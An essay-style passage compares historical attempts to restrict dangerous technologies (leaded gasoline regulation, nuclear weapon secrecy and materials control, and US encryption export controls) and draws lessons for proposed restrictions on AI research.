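During those decades, companies that profited from the additive paid for almost all the research on it. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors gave $130,000 to start a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati under Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who had spoken first for the industry in 1925. Their influence extended to advertising, and in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop telling customers that Ethyl gasoline was dangerous.

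Kehoe compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did other jobs in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and inferred that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Henderson and others had already objected that lead probably contaminated everyone in the building. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for a less contaminated comparison group in a remote farming village outside Mexico City, but he found lead there too, in the food, the utensils and the villagers' excreta. He took this as proof that people had always lived with lead. But the villagers' lead wasn't evidence of safety either, because lead could be widespread due to pollution, and even a natural amount could be harmful.

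Clair Patterson began studying lead pollution because stray lead kept contaminating his samples at the California Institute of Technology, where he was using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth. He developed exceptionally clean laboratory methods, which he used first to date the Earth at about 4.5 billion years and then to trace the contamination. He used layers of Greenland ice to date changes in atmospheric lead. In a 1965 article, he argued that people's exposure to lead was about a hundred times the natural level. He and his colleagues later estimated that lead in the body had increased about six hundredfold.

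Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal. He recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it, and called its estimate of natural lead "remarkably naïve". According to Patterson, representatives of Ethyl offered him research money in the hope of favourable results. After he refused, he lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe testified that there was no evidence of danger to the public. A week later, Patterson told the same committee that public health agencies should not rely on the industry to judge its own product.

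Patterson had shown that the lead was unnatural, but had not measured its effects on people. Herbert Needleman, a paediatric researcher and co-author of the European history, measured them using milk teeth, which record past exposure that a blood test misses. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored about five points lower on IQ tests on average. The industry dismissed the difference as small. Psychologists scale IQ tests to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 percent of people score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If everyone lost five points, about 4.8 percent would score below 70 and about 1 percent above 130.

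A study of this kind cannot prove cause by itself, since children with more lead often had other disadvantages. Needleman's opponents attacked his methods and his character, but later research supported him. A 2005 pooled analysis of seven groups of children found a loss of about six IQ points as lead in the blood rose from below 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and a smaller further loss between 10 and 20. In the 1960s, American health officials had treated only levels of 60 and above as elevated.

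### The American phase-down

The United States began taking lead out of gasoline mainly to protect catalytic converters rather than children's health. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars by 1975, and carmakers planned to meet it with these converters, which turn exhaust gases such as carbon monoxide into less harmful ones. Lead coats the catalyst and stops it from working. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now wanted lead out of the fuel. According to the opinion in *Amoco v. EPA*, on the legal website Justia, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore issued fuel rules for the new cars that took effect on 1 July 1974. Filling stations had to offer unleaded gasoline, but older cars could go on using leaded.

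EPA medical officers wanted a separate limit based on health, because they feared that lead would return if someone invented a converter that tolerated it. In late 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead to an average of half a gram per gallon across all their gasoline over five years. The industry replied with a newspaper advertisement claiming that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000.

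Ethyl, DuPont and others sued, and a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down by two votes to one. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

The case depended on a phrase in the Clean Air Act, which let the EPA control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health". The companies argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable, and that it had to consider gasoline lead by itself. Judge J. Skelly Wright answered that something can be a danger without causing harm, as when a hurricane threatens a town but misses it. He reasoned that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so a small chance of a great harm may justify a rule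 as well as a large chance of a lesser one. He also let the EPA consider lead from exhaust together with the lead people already got from food and paint, because the harm comes from the total.

The ruling is narrower than it sounds, though its reasoning appeals to people who worry about unlikely catastrophes. Wright was interpreting one provision, and he pointed out that another section of the same law required actual harm before the EPA could act. The agency had produced a detailed review of the medical evidence, found a "significant" risk, and ordered a gradual reduction instead of an immediate ban. The court reduced how much the government had to prove, but it did not shift the burden of proof to the companies. Environmental Law Reporter, commenting soon afterwards, took the close vote and the long opinions as signs of how hard judges found it to review rules about future harm.

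In 1982 the EPA changed the limit to 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline and allowed refiners to trade lead credits. A refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed earned credits, which it could sell to one that used more. For example, a refinery that made 100 million gallons with 0.9 grams of lead per gallon could sell credits for 20 tonnes of lead. An older refinery could buy those credits while it installed the equipment to make high-octane fuel without lead. The total amount of lead stayed within the limit, but the refineries that could cut lead most cheaply did so first.

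LEAD Action News, an Australian campaign newsletter, cites a 1985 EPA study that put the benefits of removing lead at more than ten times the cost. The agency cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. Refiners could save credits from 1985 and use them until the end of 1987, which rewarded early reductions and made the steepest cut easier to meet. Little leaded fuel was still in use on the road when a complete ban for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996.

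The average blood lead level of American children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and household paint in this period, so gasoline does not account for the whole drop. But between 1976 and 1980, the use of lead in gasoline fell by half and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37 percent, which is hard to explain if exhaust had contributed very little of the lead in people's blood.

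When refiners removed lead, many replaced it with MTBE, a compound that raised octane cheaply and reduced smog. But by the end of the 1990s, MTBE had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater, as the legal scholar Thomas McGarity recounts in *MTBE*.

In Europe, too, the move to lead-free fuel depended on more than concern about children. Britain asked for lead-free fuel in 1983 after a well-funded public campaign about health. Germany supported the request because it wanted catalytic converters to reduce the air pollution that was killing its forests. Nigel Haigh, who wrote the European Union part of Needleman and Gee's history, doubts that the 1985 directive would have passed as quickly without both concerns. He wonders what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that could tolerate lead.

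### The end of leaded gasoline worldwide

In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). That year UNEP set up a partnership with governments, companies and campaign groups to persuade those countries to stop. The partnership had no treaty behind it and no trade bans like those of the Montreal Protocol. The partners ran workshops, paid for blood tests and published maps that embarrassed the countries still using lead. Every country in sub-Saharan Africa had switched by January 2006. One guess, in a review for UNEP, is that this would have taken at least ten years instead of five without help.

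EPA's *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2011), an outside evaluation of the campaign, helps explain why persuasion was enough. The health evidence was strong, rich countries had decades of experience with unleaded fuel, and drivers paid only one or two cents more per litre. The campaign against leaded gasoline cost about $6 million. Some suppliers still resisted. Executives of Associated Octel, a British manufacturer of the additive, bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it, and were later convicted. Africanews (2021) reported that North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped selling leaded gasoline by 2016. Iraq and Yemen followed, and Algeria's filling stations ran out in July 2021.

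UNEP announced that the end of leaded gasoline would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and save the world economy $2.45 trillion a year. The figures come from Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield of California State University, Northridge, who added up estimates of the benefits in the United States, including longer lives, higher earnings from higher IQs and less violent crime. They then scaled the result by the size of the economy:

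world benefit = US benefit × (world GDP ÷ US GDP)

The best estimate was $2.44 trillion, or about 4 percent of world GDP, with a range of $1.74 trillion to $2.83 trillion. The formula assumes that lead costs every country the same share of its income, although countries differ in how many cars they have, how much lead they used and how close people live to traffic. The link between lead and crime is also disputed.

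The estimate covers the entire phase-out since the 1970s, so Algeria's decision accounts for very little of it. IISD dates the announcement of the study to October 2011, and NRDC's *Global Phase-out of Lead in Gasoline Succeeds* already gave the same figure of 1.2 million lives when some 175 countries had removed lead. UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits* added that leaded gasoline had caused about 90 percent of human exposure to lead. The court in the Ethyl case had attributed the same percentage of lead in the air to leaded gasoline, but said that most people got more of their lead from food than from air, though some of the lead in food had settled from the air. The benefits were certainly large, but the estimate in the trillions is a rough extrapolation.

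The ban also exempts aircraft fuel. Many small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel because they need its high octane rating. In October 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from these aircraft contributes to air pollution that endangers public health.

### Who must prove safety, and how late a ban can come

Touart's position in 1925 is easy to apply to AI. Developers would have to provide evidence of safety before release, and critics would not have to prove harm afterwards. *Changing Lanes* draws a milder lesson, that people should listen to critics before a harmful system becomes widespread. Its example is a tool Amazon built to screen job applications, which turned out to be biased against women.

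The history suggests that such a rule would need careful design. Ethyl had studies to show in 1925, and they counted in its favour. If a company must prove safety but also chooses the tests, pays the researchers and approves the drafts, the result may closely resemble Kehoe's laboratory. The standard of proof also matters. Henderson had wanted "absolute proof" of no danger to the public, a standard few useful products could meet. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked for careful and prolonged study, which is more practical but takes time. Hayhurst admitted in a private letter that he shared the health concerns but feared progress could not continue under such restrictions "if we are to survive among the nations". AI companies make much the same argument about foreign competitors.

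The critics in 1925 wanted leaded gasoline off the market while scientists learned more about it, but none of them wanted to stop research. Their argument therefore supports testing AI systems before release much better than it supports a ban on developing new designs. Supporting a research ban also requires believing that a system could do great harm before anyone sells it. The gasoline additive killed people during development, including in the Dayton laboratory, but it could not spread by itself.

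The history of leaded gasoline also gives some support to waiting for evidence, because a ban was still worthwhile after half a century of use. Cars released more lead every year, so ending its use prevented further harm. Many uses of AI are like this. If a hiring program turns out to be unfair, a government can ban it, and the next applicants will be better off.

But the ban did not undo the damage. The effects on children's brains are mostly permanent, and lead from exhaust will remain in some soils for centuries. Society survived the harm and corrected the policy, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that left nobody able to correct anything. Suppose a technology has a 1 percent chance each year of causing such a catastrophe. The chance of getting through fifty years, roughly the time from the first sale of leaded gasoline to the first health limit, is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent,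 which leaves a 40 percent chance that a ban would come too late to help anyone. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the dispute over superintelligence is largely about whether the real figure is anywhere near that high. If it is, the success of the late ban on lead does not justify delaying restrictions on AI research.

Governments never tried to suppress the method of making tetraethyl lead, which chemists had published in the nineteenth century. As with CFCs, the method is of little use without a chemical plant. A producer would also struggle to find customers, because leaded fuel ruins the catalytic converters in most modern cars. People did withhold information about the harm and the alternatives. Officials left the Commerce Department's report and the Navy's fuel tests unpublished, and a federal order kept competitors from criticising Ethyl's product. More openness would probably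 have ended the use of lead in gasoline sooner.

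## Nuclear weapon design: secret knowledge and controlled materials

Governments have tried to control both the knowledge and the materials needed to make nuclear weapons, whereas they left the chemistry of CFCs and leaded gasoline public. The record suggests that controlling the materials worked better. Physicists made the first attempt to control the knowledge, before any government took much interest. Their attempt is the closest precedent for AI researchers who might agree to withhold their own results.

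### Szilard's campaign

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split in two, which physicists call fission. The split releases energy and a few new neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Whether this chain reaction keeps going depends on

k = ν × p

where ν is the average number of neutrons that one fission releases and p is the share of them that cause another fission. If k is above 1, each round of fissions is larger than the last. If ν is 2, more than half of the neutrons must cause a new fission. If ν is 3.5, about 29 percent is enough. In January 1939 nobody had measured ν, and anyone who wanted to know whether reactors or bombs were possible needed that number.

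Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had thought of a chain reaction in 1933. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

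Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission, and he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions. People who disagree about superintelligence often differ in the same way over what being conservative means.

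By mid-March the Columbia physicists had estimated that a fission releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to have the journal delay printing. But a team in Paris under Frédéric Joliot had just reported in *Nature* that fission releases some neutrons, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the exact number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished. He also argued that silence would put pressure on Joliot, because Columbia would know the French results while the French would not know Columbia's.

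Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

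The French refused in early April. Joliot believed in open, international science, and his team thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They needed to publish first to raise money for reactors. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. A news release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced their discovery. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), the official American history of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. The French also overestimated the competition, believing that physicists everywhere were working on the problem when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment.

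On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier to achieve than it was. Physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously.

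### The voluntary review of 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American scientists mostly continued. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and asked a government committee to act on secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications that could have established their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

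Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then organised a review through the National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists. Journal editors sent him papers they had doubts about publishing, which he mailed to a small committee. The committee approved harmless papers and restricted the rest to selected readers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April and Weart to around the beginning of June, but they agree that the system was voluntary and effective. German troops were defeating France at the time, which helped Breit win support. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

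One withheld result was the finding by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson, in early 1940, that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This mattered because the reactors physicists had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually persuaded him. German physicists later made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

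Secrecy probably slowed the German project, but Germany might well have failed anyway. In 1942 its army decided a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the project stayed small. People have nevertheless cited Szilard as a model of successful foresight. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a study by Katja Grace that checked whether this story was true and had lessons for AI.

Szilard wanted to keep Germany from benefiting from uranium research, but he was not trying to prevent the bomb from being built. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support the research. His campaign therefore shows how one side in a race can protect its lead, not how to get every side to stop. He also had advantages that AI researchers lack. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through the office of one journal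 editor.

### Born secret

After World War II, American officials considered two ways to control the bomb. Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes a plan that relied on international control of the physical materials and explicitly not on secrecy. The Soviet Union rejected the version presented to the United Nations because the Soviets wanted the United States to give up its weapons first. Meanwhile, in April 1946, a Senate committee added a severe secrecy provision to the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act.

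The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on making fissionable material or using it to produce power. The new Atomic Energy Commission could release whatever it judged safe. In *About the blog*, on his blog Restricted Data, Wellerstein points out that Congress deliberately wrote "all data" rather than limiting the category to data created by the government.

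Under the Act's "born secret" rule, information on these subjects is classified from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Ordinarily, information becomes classified when an official decides that it should be. A physicist who worked out part of a bomb design at home could break the law by publishing it. Congress revised the Act in 1954 to let private companies use some of the data to build power stations, but it kept the rule.

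Secrecy had already failed against the most important rival. Soviet spies obtained bomb designs from Los Alamos during the war, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American weapon in 1949. A law against publication was unlikely to stop a state that had agents inside the laboratory.

### The magazine case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written it without access to classified documents. Officials replied that the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite the secret parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, said he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could have discovered such an important secret. The magazine refused to change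 the article, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren granted an injunction that stopped *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article while the case continued. The magazine argued that Morland's information was already public. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, stated under oath that the article contained design concepts that were not in the public literature. Warren accepted this and added that even public facts can become something new when a skilled person selects and combines them. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build the weapon sooner.

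Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the error. If he wrongly ruled against the government, the mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The judges in the Ethyl case had also given weight to unlikely but severe harms, though they had a detailed review of medical evidence. Warren never estimated how likely the article was to contribute to a nuclear war. Without such an estimate, his argument could justify suppressing almost anything with some connection to a large enough disaster.

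The magazine appealed. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that revealed much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, records only that the court dismissed the appeal on 1 October. The magazine published Morland's article in its November issue. *The Secret That Exploded*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, notes that independent experts said the article contained no "secret" to building a hydrogen bomb.

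The outcome left open whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress information that private people work out for themselves. The Progressive had wanted an answer, and complained in *Wrestling with Leviathan* that the government was trying to "abort a ruling". Warren's decision does not bind other courts, and later rulings that treat computer code as speech would make a born-secret rule for AI harder to defend.

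The case also showed that prior restraint can confirm the information it is meant to suppress. To get the injunction, the government had to declare publicly that Morland was largely right, which signalled to foreign weapons programmes that his article was worth finding. An agency that blocked a paper on AI training would similarly reveal that the method probably works.

There is little evidence that the publication caused harm. Warren counted five countries with hydrogen bombs in 1979. Since then, only two more countries, India and North Korea, have claimed to have tested one, and many experts doubt India's claim. Reading Morland's article might have saved either country's designers some time, but nobody has shown that it did.

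### How much did secret designs matter?

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the "Nth Country Experiment" to test how far a country could get toward designing a bomb without secret information. The experiment is described by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents. The laboratory hired young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a militarily useful bomb from open publications. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody would give away an answer through a facial expression.

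Three physicists took part, and they finished in about three years. After they briefed officials around the country, an experienced weapons designer told them that their bomb would have worked, with explosive power of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The government then classified most of their report. They had produced restricted data by reading public books and thinking, and the born-secret rule covers data produced that way.

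The experiment is limited as evidence, partly because nobody built the bomb. James Frank, who designed the experiment, did not think just any three physicists could have designed the bomb, because these three were among the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also argued that understanding is much harder to transfer than blueprints, since much weapons work depends on skills learned through practice. The physicists knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of open literature to draw on, so their success is weak evidence of what secrecy could achieve in 1940. They also saw no way to design a reliable hydrogen bomb without test explosions, which other countries can usually detect.

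For a simpler bomb, though, the design had taken about three person-years and was a minor part of the cost. The report estimated that the plants to make the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, would cost about $60 million to build and would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year to run.

### Counting the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material rather than ideas. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors check the accounts of each plant by calculating

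unexplained loss = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because measurements are never exact. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, 10 kilograms could disappear within the margin of error. The agency therefore also uses cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved material between inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this system as a model for monitoring AI chips. It cites over 700 monitored facilities, more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals.

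In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. This weakens Max More's claim that the spread of nuclear weapons shows relinquishment cannot work, although alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also helped limit the spread. The system has also failed in several cases. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites.

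Controlling material depends partly on controlling knowledge. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium, and his network later sold the technology to other countries. Keeping those designs secret would have mattered more than keeping Morland's article out of print. The closest equivalent in AI is probably knowledge of how to manufacture advanced chips.

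### Two lessons for AI

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for restricting research that would bring superintelligence closer. They want an international body to decide which AI research is restricted, as American officials decide which nuclear data is restricted. They acknowledge that the constitutional question is unresolved. They also cite the secret programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War as evidence that governments can steer researchers by paying them well.

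The Act is a better precedent for restricting publication than for restricting research. It limited who could share nuclear knowledge while government laboratories kept designing new weapons. A country that copied this approach for AI would classify the research and continue it in secret, which is nearly the opposite of what MIRI wants.

Other supporters of limits on AI conclude that governments should concentrate on chips. They argue that the basic science of the bomb has been public for decades, but most groups that might want one cannot get the fissile material. Similarly, they say, it is easier to keep chips out of a country than to stop its scientists from having ideas. Chip controls would also slow research, because AI researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. Critics reply that researchers can make plenty of conceptual progress with the computers they already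 have.

Secrecy would probably work less well for AI than it did for the atomic bomb. A single nuclear result could save a rival years of experiments, as Fermi's carbon measurement might have done if it had been published. AI companies often pursue similar ideas and hire one another's researchers, so withholding one paper usually gains less time.

Dangerous nuclear results were also easier to recognise, because an editor could set aside anything on uranium fission. Even so, in June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson described the first step towards making plutonium, not having seen the connection with fission. Reviewers of AI research would face this problem constantly, since a training method that is harmless in a small model may be dangerous in a large one.

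A bomb programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, whereas an AI developer can rent chips from a cloud company. This difference is smaller for frontier models, which need thousands of chips in data centres that are hard to hide. But even the best bomb design needs a minimum amount of fissile material because of physics. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for training compute, so algorithmic progress could keep weakening controls on chips.

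## Encryption: export controls on published code

From the 1970s until 2000, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, at first by pressuring researchers and later mainly through export rules. This is the closest case to a restriction on AI designs, because the government was trying to control algorithms that researchers had published and that ordinary home computers could run, with no need for a material like the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. The government never kept the methods from people who were determined to have them, but for most of the 1990s it did keep strong encryption out of many ordinary products.

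### How public-key encryption works

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other securely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this. In a public-key system, each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. Three researchers at MIT developed the best-known version, RSA, in 1977. The sender raises the message, written as a number, to a public power, divides by the product of two prime numbers and keeps the remainder. With the primes 3 and 11 and the public power 3, the message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, and dividing by 33 leaves 31. The recipient raises 31 to the private power 7, divides by 33 and gets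 a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private power, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to recover them from their product.

### Export licences, secrecy orders and voluntary review

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it had good reason to want other countries to use weak encryption. Its strongest tool was the munitions list, which included encryption along with tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, and "export" included giving technical information to foreigners, which could cover a conference talk. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that cryptographers might break the law at its next symposium. Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend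 a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman presented the work of two of his doctoral students himself, and the government prosecuted nobody.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers patent applications. If a defence agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep it secret. Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely, and an inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 orders are in force today. Like the born-secret rule, the Act covers private inventors, but it restricts them only when an official issues an order.

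In 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and a small group in Seattle that had designed a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within the year. The Act would be a poor tool for restricting AI research, because patent examiners don't see work that a researcher never tries to patent. Google did apply for a patent on the transformer in May 2017, but the paper describing it appeared about three weeks later, so officials would have had to recognise the transformer's importance in that time.

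After the protests, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers send the NSA their manuscripts before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the author was free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many cryptographers took part during the 1980s, and most of their papers were published with few or no changes.

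Physicists had accepted a similar review in 1940, while Germany was defeating France. Cryptographers faced no such emergency, and many thought the public needed better encryption more than the NSA needed to read messages. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But voluntary review depended on the cooperation of everyone who had a copy. Outside reviewers already had copies, and the programmer John Gilmore got one and posted it online.

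### How the controls failed

Complete secrecy had also failed to keep the central idea from spreading. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption between 1970 and 1974 but did not publish it. The American researchers found the same methods independently within a few years. The public learned of the British work only in 1997.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave home computers strong public-key encryption. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for illegal export for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

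The export rules also treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Philip Karn, that he could freely export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* but needed a licence for a floppy disk containing the book's programs. PGP's supporters took advantage of this in 1997, when volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of its source code, corrected the errors and rebuilt the program. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), officials had already reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, which left authors unsure whether their books were exempt.

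The Clinton administration tried a compromise in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while two government agencies each held half of a spare key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Each call carried a block of data that identified the key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from tampering with the block. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that the checksum was too short. A random fake block passes the check about once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts, so a user's computer could try fakes until one worked, and the call would stay encrypted without giving police a usable key. Civil liberties groups and technology companies had objected to the chip from the start, and foreign customers had no reason to buy equipment whose keys the US government held. Officials had given up on the chip by 1996.

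In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Further changes in 1998 allowed companies to export stronger encryption. In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption products of any strength after a single review, and let programmers post open-source encryption code online if they notified officials. American companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who could sell products based on the same mathematics without restriction.

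### What the controls achieved, and what they cost

The government's main success was that companies obeyed the rules. In the 1990s it readily approved encryption products for export only if their keys were short, usually 40 bits. An attacker can break a cipher with such short keys by trying every key, and each extra bit doubles the work.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
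|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines while they were idle. An intelligence agency could have done it much faster. Some companies did not want to maintain two versions, so they sold the weak one to Americans as well. How much intelligence the NSA gained from this is still secret.

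The export rules of the 1990s were meant to expose foreign communications, but the weak keys they left behind were still exposing American ones fifteen years after the rules ended. Many web servers continued to accept these keys to support old browsers. In 2015 two groups of researchers described attacks, known as FREAK and Logjam, that could trick a modern browser and server into using them. Breaking one of the old 512-bit RSA keys took several hours and about $100 of rented computing time. Logjam affected 8.4 percent of the million most popular websites.

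Yudkowsky and Soares expect a ban on publishing AI algorithms to stop nearly all corporations but miss a few individuals, which is roughly what happened with encryption. Those individuals were enough to defeat the encryption policy, because PGP on a home computer was as secure as anything a company could sell. An AI design is less useful to an individual than PGP was, as long as training a frontier model takes thousands of chips.

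### What the court held in Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit supports a much smaller claim than the one people often cite it to prove, which is that computer code is free speech and the US government therefore cannot restrict it. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make fun of the export rules. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short output that is practically impossible to reverse. Snuffle, which took up less than four printed pages, turned any good hash function into a cipher. A regulator who wanted to list dangerous AI methods would have the same trouble, because researchers can combine parts that are harmless separately.

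The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the program, a paper about it and a set of instructions in English. It later dropped this requirement for the paper. He sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. She then found the State Department's rules unconstitutional and, in 1997, the Commerce Department's.

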